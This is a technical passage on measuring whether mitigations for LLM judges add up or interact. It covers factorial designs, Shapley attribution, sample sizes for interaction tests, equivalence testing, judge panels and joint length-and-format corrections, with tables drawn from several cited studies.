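Testing one mitigation at a time can't reveal an interaction, because no set-up contains two mitigations. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) measured stereotypes in language models' answers. Its main experiment varied a question's task, role, perspective and tone one at a time, so it couldn't reveal interactions either. In a separate grid of all 24 combinations of a few settings, the interaction between task and tone accounted for 4.7% of the variation in answers, about five times as much as tone alone. These figures describe the chosen settings, so they don't show how common interactions are in general.

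Testing each mitigation alone and then all of them together shows whether the combined gain equals the sum of the individual gains, but not which mitigations overlap. The interactions can also sum to zero even when mitigations do interact, since a negative interaction between A and B can cancel a positive one between A and C.

Removing one mitigation from the full stack measures how much it adds when the others are present. In the overlapping example, removing A reduces the total gain by one point and removing B doesn't change it, so both seem to contribute little, even though removing both loses four points. Summing the gains from each mitigation alone overstates their combined effect, giving seven points instead of four.

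*Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) tests removing elements from a five-element prompt that a language model uses to check a security scanner's alerts. Removing the first element alone raised the score for filtering out false alarms by 4.8 points, but removing it together with two others lowered the score by 14.3 points. The paper recommends that studies of prompts also test joint removals. All the filtering percentages are multiples of 1/21, so the rise of 4.8 points could be a single alert, and the paper warns against generalizing from the individual effects.

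A team that has tested three mitigations alone and by removing each from the full stack already has the full factorial. Its eight set-ups are the baseline, three single mitigations, three pairs and the full stack. From these it can estimate an average, three main effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction. Zhu and colleagues describe variation in benchmark scores with the same eight terms, but their formula keeps only the average and the main effects. If a judge is lenient on reasoning tasks and strict on creative ones, that interaction counts as noise in their formula.

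In field experiments, each participant usually receives only one combination of treatments, so testing more combinations leaves fewer people in each. Muralidharan and colleagues therefore advise researchers who care mainly about separate effects to assign no one to the combined treatment. This advice doesn't apply to LLM judges, because a judge can evaluate the same item under every combination of mitigations. Extra combinations require more calls to the judge but no more human labels.

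When there are many mitigations, a fractional factorial design tests only a chosen subset of the combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) uses one to test four additions to a coding agent that configures scientific simulations: a search tool, two forms of automatic checking and a memory sheet. The researchers ran eight of the 16 combinations, chosen so that two-way interactions can't distort the average effect of any addition. However, this design mixes the two-way interactions together in pairs, so an observed interaction could be between two of the additions or between the other two.

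Whether a half-fraction can test additivity depends on the number of mitigations. With three, it cannot, because each mitigation's separate effect is confounded with the interaction of the other two. With five, the standard half-fraction of 16 set-ups separates all the two-way interactions, provided the higher-order ones are negligible.

The results from a fraction of the set-ups can also be used to predict the scores of the missing ones, and running one of those checks the prediction. In the simulation study, adding up the average effects gives a predicted score of about 0.923 for the agent with both checks and the memory sheet. The researchers ran this combination separately, and it scored 0.911. That difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so it is weak evidence for or against the gains adding up. The agent also scored 0.910 with no additions, which left little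 room for any of them to help.

### Who gets the credit

Papers often present a stack as a sequence, in which each row adds one mitigation and credits it with the increase. The credit then depends on the order. In the overlapping example, the two possible orders give:

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| B first | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Average of both | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

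Both orders account for the whole joint gain, but A's share is all of it in one order and a quarter in the other. Removing the mitigations in reverse order doesn't help, because each gets the same credit as when it was added. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) points this out for the same problem in investment.

*Concorde* (2025) shows how much the order of changes can alter their measured effects in processor design. Smaller caches and a smaller load queue, which holds pending reads from memory, both slow a processor down. If the load queue shrinks first, almost all of the slowdown appears to come from the caches, but if the caches shrink first, much more of it appears to come from the load queue.

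The last row of the table shows the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that averages each mitigation's credit over all possible orders of adding the mitigations. The credits no longer depend on an arbitrary order, and they still sum to the total, as *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) explains for bank forecasts. Five mitigations can be added in 120 orders, but the calculation needs only the 32 set-ups of the full factorial.

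With two mitigations, each one's Shapley value is its separate gain plus half the interaction. For A this is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, and for B it is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Two perfectly additive mitigations with gains of 2.5 and 1.5 points would have the same values, so Shapley values can't show whether gains add. They also don't measure what a team that already uses A would gain by adding B, which is y(AB) − y(A), or zero here.

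### How many items an interaction needs

An interaction combines four measured scores, each with its own error, so it is harder to measure than a simple gain. Mark each verdict 1 if it matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose these marks have the same standard deviation σ in every set-up and the same correlation ρ between any two set-ups. Each comparison is a sum of scores multiplied by coefficients c that add up to zero. On n shared items, its variance is

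$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(\sum_j c_j^2 + \rho\sum_{j\neq m} c_j c_m\Big) = \frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}\sum_j c_j^2$$

The two sides are equal because, when the coefficients add up to zero, the products c_j c_m sum to minus the sum of the squares. The factor in front is the same for every comparison, so only the squared coefficients matter:

- A simple gain, y(A) − y(0), has coefficients 1 and −1. Their squares sum to 2.
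- A two-way interaction has coefficients 1, −1, −1 and 1. Their squares sum to 4, so its standard error is √(4/2) = √2 times that of a simple gain.
- The joint gain from three mitigations minus their separate gains is y(ABC) − y(A) − y(B) − y(C) + 2y(0). The squares sum to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 8, so the standard error is √(8/2) = 2 times that of a simple gain.

Using the same items throughout multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of paired comparison for language models.

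Soumik estimates that 400 pairs are enough to detect a gain of about 4 to 5 points, meaning that a true gain of this size would be statistically significant 80% of the time. Taking 4.5 points as the starting value gives these sample sizes:

| Comparison | Detectable with 400 pairs | Pairs to detect 4.5 points | Pairs to detect 2.25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gain | 4.5 points | 400 | 1,600 |
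| Two-way interaction | 6.4 points | 800 | 3,200 |
| Three together minus separate gains | 9.0 points | 1,600 | 6,400 |

The sample sizes in the table may be too low. Soumik's estimate assumes that the mitigation changes whether the judge is right on only 40 to 50 of the 400 pairs. If D of n verdicts change in this way, the standard error of the gain is roughly √D/n, and the detectable gain is 2.8 standard errors. That gives 4.7 points for 45 changes. But step-by-step reasoning fixed or broke 95 of Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts, and at that rate the detectable gain is 6.8 points. The required sample sizes would then more than double.

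After comparing many pairs of models on the same questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) suggests estimating the variance of the difference between two models on a single question as p(1 − p), where p is one model's accuracy. For a judge that is right 65% of the time on 400 pairs, this gives a detectable gain of 6.7 points, which is similar to the earlier figure.

The table shows that an interaction half the size of a gain needs eight times as many items. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, gives twice that figure because he compares the interaction with a main effect, which is the average of A's gains with and without B. This average uses all four scores, with coefficients of ½ and −½ whose squares sum to 1, so it is more precise than a simple gain over the baseline. Muralidharan and colleagues measure gains against the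 baseline and get eight, which is the relevant number for a team adding mitigations to a plain judge.

The number of pairs needed also depends on the likely size of the interaction. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, a guide for psychologists, distinguishes effects that a second factor reverses, removes or only weakens. Suppose B alone gains 4.5 points. If B loses 4.5 points when A is present, the interaction is −9 points, and detecting it takes about 200 pairs. If A cancels B's gain, the test needs 800. If A removes 70% of the gain, the test needs about 1,600. The statistics blog Data Colada similarly calculated that weakening an effect by this much requires twice the sample needed when the effect is removed entirely.

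These planning figures assume equal correlations. That assumption is unnecessary once the data are in, because the interaction can be calculated for each item as its mark with both mitigations, minus its marks with each mitigation alone, plus its baseline mark. The average of these scores over all items is I, and their spread gives its standard error. In the overlapping example, the score is −1 for the 30 shared fixes and 0 for the other 970 pairs, so the interaction is −3 points with a standard error of about 0.5. A real judge would have a larger standard error, because its verdicts also change at random between calls.

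Repeated runs can reduce this random part. Wang finds that when two models answer the same questions, this part is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, a difference typically has to reach 11 points to be significant. Pairing the two models' results by question lowers this to 8, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

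Combining repeated runs of a judge can itself become a mitigation. Averaging the agreement scores from five runs of a single-call judge measures the same judge more precisely, but taking the majority of the five verdicts creates an ensemble. Lowering the temperature would also change the judge, and Miller advises against doing that just to reduce noise. In a test of three stacked mitigations, the baseline should get the most repeated runs because its coefficient of 2 accounts for half of the sum of squared coefficients.

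The standard error should be larger when test items are related. Soumik's 400 pairs come from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions, but the significance tests treat the pairs as independent. A mitigation that works well on one question will probably help on several of the pairs from that question. Miller recalculated the standard errors for three real benchmarks with related questions and found that they were about three times, 1.9 times and 1.1 times as large as the simple formula suggested. Treating all the pairs from one question as a group corrects the standard error.

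The set-ups must also cover the same items. In Lail and Markham's experiments, a content filter refused different items depending on the prompt, so the number of scored items varied. They repeated the main comparisons on the 1,710 items shared by four of their main runs, and no accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points. A larger shift would have meant that some of the apparent gain came from losing difficult items.

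### When "not significant" doesn't mean additive

A non-significant interaction doesn't show that the gains add, though it is commonly misread that way. Suppose a test with 400 pairs gives an interaction of −2 points. With the planning figures above, the standard error is about 2.3 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from −6.5 to +2.5. If the separate gains were 4 and 3 points, the data would fit both perfect additivity, a joint gain of 7 points, and a joint gain of half a point.

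A claim of additivity needs an equivalence test. The team first decides how large an interaction it can ignore, say two points in either direction. It can call the gains additive only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that range. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such tests with limits chosen in advance. If the true interaction is zero, the team needs about 4,400 pairs for an 80% chance of passing the two-point test. Few human-labelled datasets for judges are that large, so many teams will have to report that their results are inconclusive.

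A test of whether A weakens B also has to be on the difference between B's gain on its own and its gain on top of A, rather than on whether each gain is significant. The two gains might be 5 and 4 points, with the first just reaching significance and the second just missing it. Data Colada lists comparing significance levels as a likely reason why so many small studies report interactions.

A significant interaction from a small study is likely to be exaggerated, because only unusually large estimates reach statistical significance. Muralidharan and colleagues calculate the size of this exaggeration for an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a gain over the baseline. If the true interaction is half the size of that gain, significant estimates are on average about 2.5 times the true value.

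### Picking the best set-up

A full factorial with three mitigations produces eight scores, and most teams will want to use the set-up with the highest score, which is probably too high. If all eight set-ups are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will be, on average, 1.42 standard errors above the true value. For a judge with 65% agreement on 400 pairs, the standard error is 2.4 points, so the highest score would be about 3.4 points too high on average.

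Using the same items for all eight scores reduces the problem, because an easy sample raises them all together. With the planning figures above, the highest score would still be about 1.6 points above the average of the eight, even if no mitigation had any effect.

Tuning a combination and measuring it on the same data can overstate its gain. Lail and Markham blended scores from a small and a large model, using the weights that worked best on their data. The blend scored 83.2% on the tuning data but 80.2% on held-out items, below the 81.5% that the large model reached with eight calls and no blending. The held-out set had only about 340 items, so some of the drop could be chance.

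The simulation study also used separate tasks for selection and final evaluation. On the 17 selection tasks, the set-up with one check and the memory sheet scored highest, at 0.921, while the set-up with both checks and no memory sheet scored 0.917. On the ten harder tasks reserved for the final evaluation, the second set-up did better, scoring 0.781 against 0.768 for the first.

The winning judge therefore needs a new test on pairs that weren't used to select it, with new human labels. Only the winner and the baseline have to run again. If the team expects a gain of 4.5 points, it will need about 400 new pairs, by the earlier estimate.

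Testing many set-ups also produces more false positives. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this by counting every comparison the user ran, including unreported ones. Before correction, Soumik found significant gains for five of 20 combinations of judge and mitigation. After correction, three remained significant in the regression but only two in a simpler paired test.

### What to fix before seeing the data

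Lail and Markham saved their judging criteria to a code repository before collecting any data, so they couldn't adjust the wording to suit the results. A test of additivity offers more choices of this kind, and a written plan should settle them in advance:

- the human labels, the tie rule, and whether the interaction is in percentage points or log-odds;
- the set-ups to run, with the exact prompts, model versions, temperature and number of calls;
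- the items, how they are grouped, and what happens when a judge refuses or gives no readable verdict;
- the smallest interaction that would change a decision, and the number of pairs needed to detect it;
- the range within which the team will call the gains additive;
- the comparisons to test and the correction for testing several;
- the rule for choosing a winner, and the labelled pairs set aside to check it.

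## Combining prompt changes, repeated calls and score corrections

Lail and Markham tested two mitigations on two judges. One added a sentence of criteria for the type of task to the prompt, and the other averaged eight ratings of each answer. They ran each judge with neither mitigation, with each one alone and with both, which are the four set-ups needed to check whether the gains add up. Each judge rated four answers to each of 1,753 RewardBench 2 questions, with reasoning switched off.

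### Criteria and averaging

The last two columns of the table give the accuracy the two mitigations would reach together if their gains added exactly, first in percentage points and then in log-odds.

| Judge | Baseline | Criteria | Eight calls | Both | Sum in points | Sum in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 74.7% | 81.5% | 83.6% | 84.5% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 74.1% | 82.7% | 83.4% | 84.5% | 84.0% |

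For GPT-5.4, criteria alone add 3.0 points and averaging alone adds 9.8, so simple addition predicts 84.5% accuracy with both. The judge reached 83.6%, an interaction of −0.9 points. Adding the gains in log-odds gives a closer prediction of 83.7%. On that scale, criteria multiply the odds of a correct verdict by 1.17 and averaging multiplies them by 1.74, which raises the baseline odds from 2.53 to 5.13. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy with both is slightly below the prediction on either scale.

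These shortfalls are small compared with the noise. GPT-5.4's gain from criteria is significant with one call (+3.0) and with eight (+2.1), but the difference between those gains isn't significant. Judging by the significance levels in the paper, the standard error of that difference could be as large as 1.2 points. With an error that large, the difference also wouldn't pass an equivalence test with a limit of two points.

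Some of the overlap may come from counting ties as wrong. Criteria cut GPT-5.4's tie rate from 20.4% to 17.4% with one call and from 4.5% to 3.2% with eight. If each tie earned half a point, the four scores would be 81.9%, 83.4%, 83.7% and 85.2%. Adding the separate gains would then give 85.2%, the same as the joint score. This again assumes that every tie is between two answers, one of them correct.

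The tie rates also partly explain why criteria still help after averaging. With one call, criteria turned 3.0 percentage points of ties into correct verdicts and left the share of clear mistakes unchanged. With eight calls, few ties remained, but criteria still cut clear mistakes from 14.0% to 13.2%. So criteria seem to improve the ratings as well as break ties.

Adding criteria raises the price of an eight-call judge only from 5.0 to 5.3 times the baseline. A team that already averages eight calls would gain 2.1 points from adding them with GPT-5.4, 2.3 with GPT-5.4 mini, 1.0 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With criteria and eight calls, GPT-5.4 mini reached 81.5% at 1.2 times the baseline price, matching GPT-5.4's eight-call score at about a quarter of the cost.

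### Why a scored example stops helping

Lail and Markham also tried adding an example to the prompt, consisting of another question, an answer and that answer's rating. They tested four versions, which used a good answer, a bad answer, one of each, or an answer from a different type of task. With one call, these raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.1 points. The bad answer helped most with one call, but with eight calls it added only 0.2 points, and the good answer lowered accuracy by 0.5.

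Their explanation is that the example and the extra calls are substitutes because both reduce the same random variation in the ratings. Once eight calls have averaged out most of that variation, adding the example reduces it only slightly further. Adding criteria barely changed how much the ratings varied from call to call but made them separate good answers from bad ones more clearly, so criteria complement averaging.

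In Yagubyan's data, differences between repeated calls made up 44.7% of the variance in single ratings. Averaging eight calls would cut that share to about 9%, so a second noise-reducing mitigation would have little left to remove.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The interaction with averaging is −1.9 points for the bad-answer example and −0.9 for criteria, a difference of only one point. The bad-answer example also had the largest gain of the four versions with a single call, so that gain is probably overestimated, and the drop with averaging is then exaggerated too. Across all four versions, the mean gain fell from about 1.2 points to zero. It is also unclear how the example reduces noise. If it only moved all four ratings up or down together, the same answer would still win.

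Adding the bad-answer example to criteria and averaging didn't help. GPT-5.4 scored 82.6%, against 83.6% without the example, and the price rose from 5.3 to 6.8 times the baseline. Much of the extra cost probably came from the smaller model, which this run also called eight times per answer. GPT-5.4 mini's eight-call score fell more, from 81.5% to 79.2%, which was its score before criteria were added.

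The fourth mitigation combined the two models. The small one rated every answer, and the large one re-rated those on which the small model's ratings varied most. Variation only weakly predicted errors. Given one wrong and one right verdict, the wrong one had the more variable ratings only about 60% of the time. Replacing one or two of the four ratings also rarely changed the winner. A version that varied the number of large-model calls scored 74.9% on held-out questions at 1.6 times the baseline price, while eight calls to the small model alone scored 79.2% and cost less.

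### Position swap, rubric and reasoning

Soumik combined three mitigations and compared the verdicts with human labels. Five judges each evaluated the same 400 pairs from MT-Bench in five set-ups:

- a plain prompt that asks for a verdict and a reason;
- a position swap;
- a rubric that scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5;
- step-by-step reasoning before the verdict;
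- a combined set-up, in which one prompt asks for both the rubric scores and the reasoning, and the judge sees each pair in both orders.

The table gives each gain over the plain prompt in percentage points of agreement.

| Judge | Baseline | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Sum | Combined | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | +0.8 | +2.0 | +7.2 | 10.0 | 11.5 | +1.5 |
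| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | +4.7 | +2.0 | +2.0 | 8.7 | 7.5 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | +3.0 | +2.2 | +1.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | +1.5 | −1.0 | +0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | +0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 | 0.9 | −0.5 | −1.4 |

The sums of the separate gains predict the combined gains well, to within 1.7 points for every judge. Judges with large separate gains also have large combined gains. Adding the gains in log-odds gives almost the same predictions, because agreement stays in the middle of the scale. For Claude Sonnet 4, it predicts 67.8% agreement instead of 68.0%.

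But 400 pairs are too few to establish that the gains add up. By the earlier estimates, the 95% interval extends about 6.6 points on either side of each difference, so Llama's result could come from perfect additivity or from three mitigations that overlap almost completely. The average difference across the five judges is −0.6 points, but because they all judged the same pairs, pooling them narrows the interval less than pooling five independent samples would.

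The items also differ slightly between set-ups. GPT-4o's position swap produced 391 verdicts instead of 400. In the paired test, the swap corrected 39 of GPT-4o's verdicts and made 30 correct ones wrong, a gain of about 2.3 points on the pairs that both set-ups covered. Using that figure would raise GPT-4o's sum from 0.9 to 1.7.

After correction for multiple tests, only the combined gains for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are significant in both of the paper's results tables. Flash with the combined methods had the highest agreement of any configuration, 71.0%, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison. The same combination on Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% and cost about 15 times as much.

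The main table covers five of the eight set-ups in a full factorial. It leaves out the three that combine exactly two mitigations (swap and rubric, swap and reasoning, and rubric and reasoning), so the pairwise interactions remain unknown. A team that wants to save money by dropping one of the three mitigations can't tell from these results which to drop.

### How the prompt changes a position swap

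The tie counts suggest one way the mitigations interact. People and Claude Sonnet 4 with the plain prompt each called 24% of the pairs ties. A position swap raised Claude's rate to 33%. With the combined set-up, Claude's rate was only 12%, even though that set-up also turns every disagreement into a tie.

Soumik's explanation is that a stronger prompt makes the verdicts more consistent, so fewer of them change with the order. The table also fits a simpler explanation, that Claude's verdicts changed with the order just as often but far fewer were ties in a single call. Step-by-step reasoning alone cut Claude's ties from 98 to 14. If the merged prompt also produced about 14 ties in a single call, the swap must have added about 36, close to the 33 it added to the plain prompt. Running the merged prompt once, without the swap, would show which explanation is right.

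Either way, the swap probably helps Claude more with the reasoning prompt than with the plain one. With the plain prompt, Claude already called as many ties as people did, so many of the ties the swap added must have been wrong. Claude called too few ties when it reasoned first, so the swap could add correct ones. This could explain why Claude is the only judge whose combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains, though the excess may also be chance.

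The other four judges don't follow this pattern. They called ties on only 3% to 4% of pairs with the plain prompt, and the combined set-up produced at least as many ties as the swap alone. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, ties rose from 51 to 65. All four judges' tie rates moved closer to the human rate at each step, so the swap and the better prompt shifted them in the same direction.

### Temperature, wording and answer order

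Lowering the temperature is another common way to make a judge more consistent, and its effect can depend on the prompt's wording and the order of the answers. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested these factors in combination. In one experiment, Qwen3.6-27B judged 40 items with 48 versions of the prompt, in both orders, with four calls for each combination. This made it possible to separate the variation due to wording, order and chance.

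Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the probability that two identical calls disagreed from 35% to 0.6%, but variation between prompts rose almost fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054 on the paper's scale. Suppose a judge picks answer A 60% of the time with one wording and 40% of the time with another. At temperature 0, it always picks the more likely answer, so it gives A with the first wording and B with the second. Someone who tests only one prompt would see consistent verdicts and miss this disagreement.

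A simple measure of prompt sensitivity misses this change. With few calls per prompt, chance alone makes the prompts look different from one another. For K prompts, two orders and R calls for each combination, it inflates the measured variation between prompts by

$$\frac{K-1}{2KR}\,U_{\text{call}}$$

where U_call is the probability that two identical calls disagree. For Qwen this adds 0.043 at temperature 1 and almost nothing at temperature 0. The uncorrected figure is 0.055 in both cases, because the fall in noise hides the rise in prompt dependence.

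The same process can weaken a vote across both orders. In an invented example, a judge picks the correct answer 90% of the time when that answer comes first and 30% when it comes second. If the judge votes four times on each pair, twice in each order, the majority is right on 43% of pairs and wrong on 10%, and the other 47% are two-two ties. At temperature 0, the judge always picks whichever answer comes first, so every pair ends in a two-two tie. Accuracy falls from 43% to zero if ties count as wrong, and from 67% to 50% if a coin toss settles them.

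Feng and colleagues found a milder form of this in Qwen. Lowering the temperature produced more ties, and changing only the tie rule shifted the estimated effect of lower temperature on accuracy by 9.84 points. Breaking ties by coin toss recovers half of the accuracy lost to them, so the share of two-two ties must have risen by about 20 points. The 9.84-point shift is larger than most of the gains from mitigations in Soumik's study.

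Other experiments by Feng and colleagues suggest which mitigations might work well together. Adding examples to the prompt made verdicts depend more on position, so position swaps may matter more for a judge given examples. Reasoning increased the variation between calls, although Lail and Markham had suggested that it might reduce this variation and so replace averaging. If Feng and colleagues' result holds for other judges, averaging could help more when reasoning is on.

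### Panels of judges

How much a panel of different models helps depends on how many errors its members share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on language-inference questions, each with labels from 100 people. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, averaging them reduces the variance only as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\phi}$$

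independent judges would. On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of questions, compared with about 67.5% for the average member and 71.8% for the best. On three other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But picking the best member requires labelled data, and a team without any would still do better with the panel than with a random member.

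Kohli then changed the prompt for the whole panel. Rewording it and reversing the list of labels made little difference, but asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2% and raised the correlation between errors from 0.39 to 0.46. The reasoning seems to have led the models to make the same mistakes more often. The panel's accuracy alone doesn't show how much of the loss came from these shared mistakes and how much from individual judges becoming less accurate, so a proper test of additivity would also need the change in each judge's accuracy.

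Larger panels don't solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same family of datasets and found that 32 judges gave about two effective votes, measured by whether each verdict was right or wrong. Choosing the members carefully helped more. Replacing at most two members of a panel of the five or seven most accurate judges raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges removed ranked in the top six for individual accuracy, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower. The swaps apparently helped because the strongest judges were repeating one another's verdicts.

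Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, give a procedure for choosing which judges to call. They measure how much a new judge reduces the panel's error on labelled data, given the judges already in it. They class a judge that adds almost nothing as a copy, one that helps on all kinds of item as a complement, and one that helps only on some kinds as a specialist. The procedure calls a specialist only for the kinds of item it helps on. On seven datasets with right-or-wrong labels, the full panel was more accurate than the best single judge on three and less accurate on four. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the procedure stopped after one judge.

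Panels did better at reducing average bias in ratings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged the scores of three judges and measured how far the combined score was from human ratings on average. Using three models with the same prompt and rating scale cut this bias by 28% for sentiment and 19% for toxicity. Varying the prompts and scales as well raised the reductions to 37% and 35%. Some of the extra gain for toxicity probably came from giving less weight to one bad scale, which ran from −3 to 3 and led judges to overrate toxicity. A team could avoid that scale instead.

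These results are consistent with Kohli's. One model may rate everything slightly too high and another slightly too low, and averaging their scores cancels those biases. But averaging doesn't correct the score of an item when all the models make the same mistake on it.

A panel also leaves position bias in place if its members favor the same position. In *Who Judges Matters*, which tested four families of open models, 55.4% of pairs got the opposite verdict when the answers changed places. The choice of panel members changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced by family. Swapping the order addresses position bias and balancing the panel addresses the effect of its membership, so there is a reason to use both. But swapping the order for every judge doubles the number of calls.

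### Correcting for length and format together

Score corrections need no extra calls. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a well-known one for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. The correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the question, the model and the length difference. It then sets the length difference to zero and recalculates how often each model would win. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's leaderboard from 0.93 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena's style control, introduced the same year, uses one regression to estimate each model's strength along with the effects of length and several markdown features.

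Estimating the effects of length and formatting together matters because longer answers also tend to have more formatting. In an invented example, a judge compares 100 pairs of equally good answers. It adds 0.4 points to the longer answer in each pair and 0.2 points to the one with more formatting. In 80 pairs, the longer answer also has more formatting, so it leads by 0.6 points. In the other 20, it has less formatting, so it leads by 0.2. The longer answers lead by 0.52 points on average, so an estimate that ignored formatting would overstate the effect of length by 0.12 points.

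A regression on length alone gives longer answers an average lead of 0.52, which includes some of the effect of formatting. A regression on formatting alone gives 0.44, which includes some of the effect of length. A regression on both recovers their separate effects, 0.4 for length and 0.2 for formatting.

| Longer answer | Pairs | Lead before | After two separate corrections | After a joint correction |
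|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has more formatting | 80 | +0.60 | −0.36 | 0 |
| Has less formatting | 20 | +0.20 | +0.12 | 0 |

The two separate corrections subtract 0.52 + 0.44 = 0.96 points from long, formatted answers, which had an advantage of only 0.6. The corrected scores now penalise these answers, although each correction alone would have reduced the bias. Fitting the second correction to what remains after the first brings the total closer to 0.6, but the result depends on the order. Correcting for length first removes 0.65 points, and correcting for formatting first removes 0.70.

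The joint regression can separate the effects of length and formatting only because the longer answer has less formatting in 20 of the pairs. If there were only a few such pairs, the separate coefficients would be very uncertain, though their sum might be accurate.

A score correction also has to be fitted to the prompt and number of calls it will be used with. In Soumik's data, step-by-step reasoning lowered Claude Sonnet 4's format bias from 0.68 to 0.49, so a format correction fitted to the plain prompt would be too strong for the reasoning prompt. Refitting the regression after each change to the prompt or the number of calls avoids this error and requires no new human labels if the aim is only to remove the effect of length and format.

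More recent work applies joint regression to the judge's own assessments. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 judges to compare answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail, and then fitted weights that best predicted the reference labels in each of 17 datasets. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and every judge improved. Leaving out one dataset, where style differences made the labels easy to predict, reduced the gain from 5.5 points to 4.0.

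This method can replace a rubric. With the same six attributes, fitted weights beat a rubric prompt for three of four judges and were 0.07 points behind for the fourth. A rubric lists criteria but leaves their weighting to the judge, while fitted weights are set in advance and can differ between datasets. Longer answers tended to win in one dataset and lose in another, so a single length penalty would have suited only one of them.

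In the full version, each judge compared the answers on every attribute in both orders, which took 174 calls per pair. Some of the gain over a plain verdict may therefore come from the extra calls and the balanced order. On three datasets, the gains levelled off after 128 to 256 labelled pairs, so collecting labels is a smaller obstacle than the number of calls.

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a panel of judges with a score correction that needs no labels. Each judge's verdicts are converted into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess, and a small neural network adjusts the rating updates so that the judges agree more closely. The spread between judges fell by up to 63.4%, and the average correlation with human judgements rose by 24.7%. The adjustment pulls every judge towards the consensus, which helps when their biases differ. But if most of the panel prefers markdown,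 it will pull the other judges towards markdown too.

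## When one mitigation weakens another or harms the judge

A mitigation can reduce the bias it targets and still make the judge worse. A prompt that warns against superficial features may also lead the judge to overlook real differences, and one that asks for careful reasoning may lead it to favour longer answers. A single agreement figure may not reveal either effect.

### Warnings that turn choices into ties

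Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested prompts meant to stop judges from favouring answers that merely look well sourced. Systems that search documents before answering often add source titles, citation markers or quoted snippets, which can sway a judge even when they add nothing. The researchers' benchmark, TraceJudgeBench, compares plain answers with cited ones in three kinds of pair:

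- Equivalent pairs have the same content, so the judge should call a tie.
- Clear-error pairs have one right and one wrong final answer.
- Graded pairs have two correct final answers, but the plain answer has better reasoning or support. The gap is slight in some pairs and moderate in others.

In one moderate pair, both answers give Coahuila, Mexico, as the place where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. The plain answer includes evidence about a group called the Mascogos and their link to the Black Seminoles, while the cited answer leaves out the link.

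Two annotators checked the graded pairs without knowing which answer was meant to be better. Both preferred the plain answer in 91 of 100 moderate pairs, but in only 1 of 100 slight ones, which they mostly called ties.

Three commercial judges then compared every pair in both orders, with five increasingly strict prompts. The third column below shows how often GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer when the gap was slight. The last three columns show how often each judge chose the better answer when the gap was moderate.

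| Level | Instruction | Cited wins, slight gap | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Choose the better answer | 50.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 1 | Don't prefer an answer merely for looking cited | 0% | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| 2 | Ignore citation format, length and polish | 0% | 99% | 91% | 82.5% |
| 3 | Judge correctness first, then support and reasoning | 0% | 99% | 71.5% | 79% |
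| 4 | Call a tie if both final answers are correct | 0% | 2% | 11% | 15% |

With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 was biased toward cited answers, choosing them in 85.8% of the equivalent pairs based on general-knowledge questions. The strictest prompt turned all of these verdicts into ties. But on pairs with moderate gaps, the plain prompt already led to the right choice almost every time, so stricter prompts had almost no errors to correct. Nearly all the right choices lost under stricter prompts became ties.

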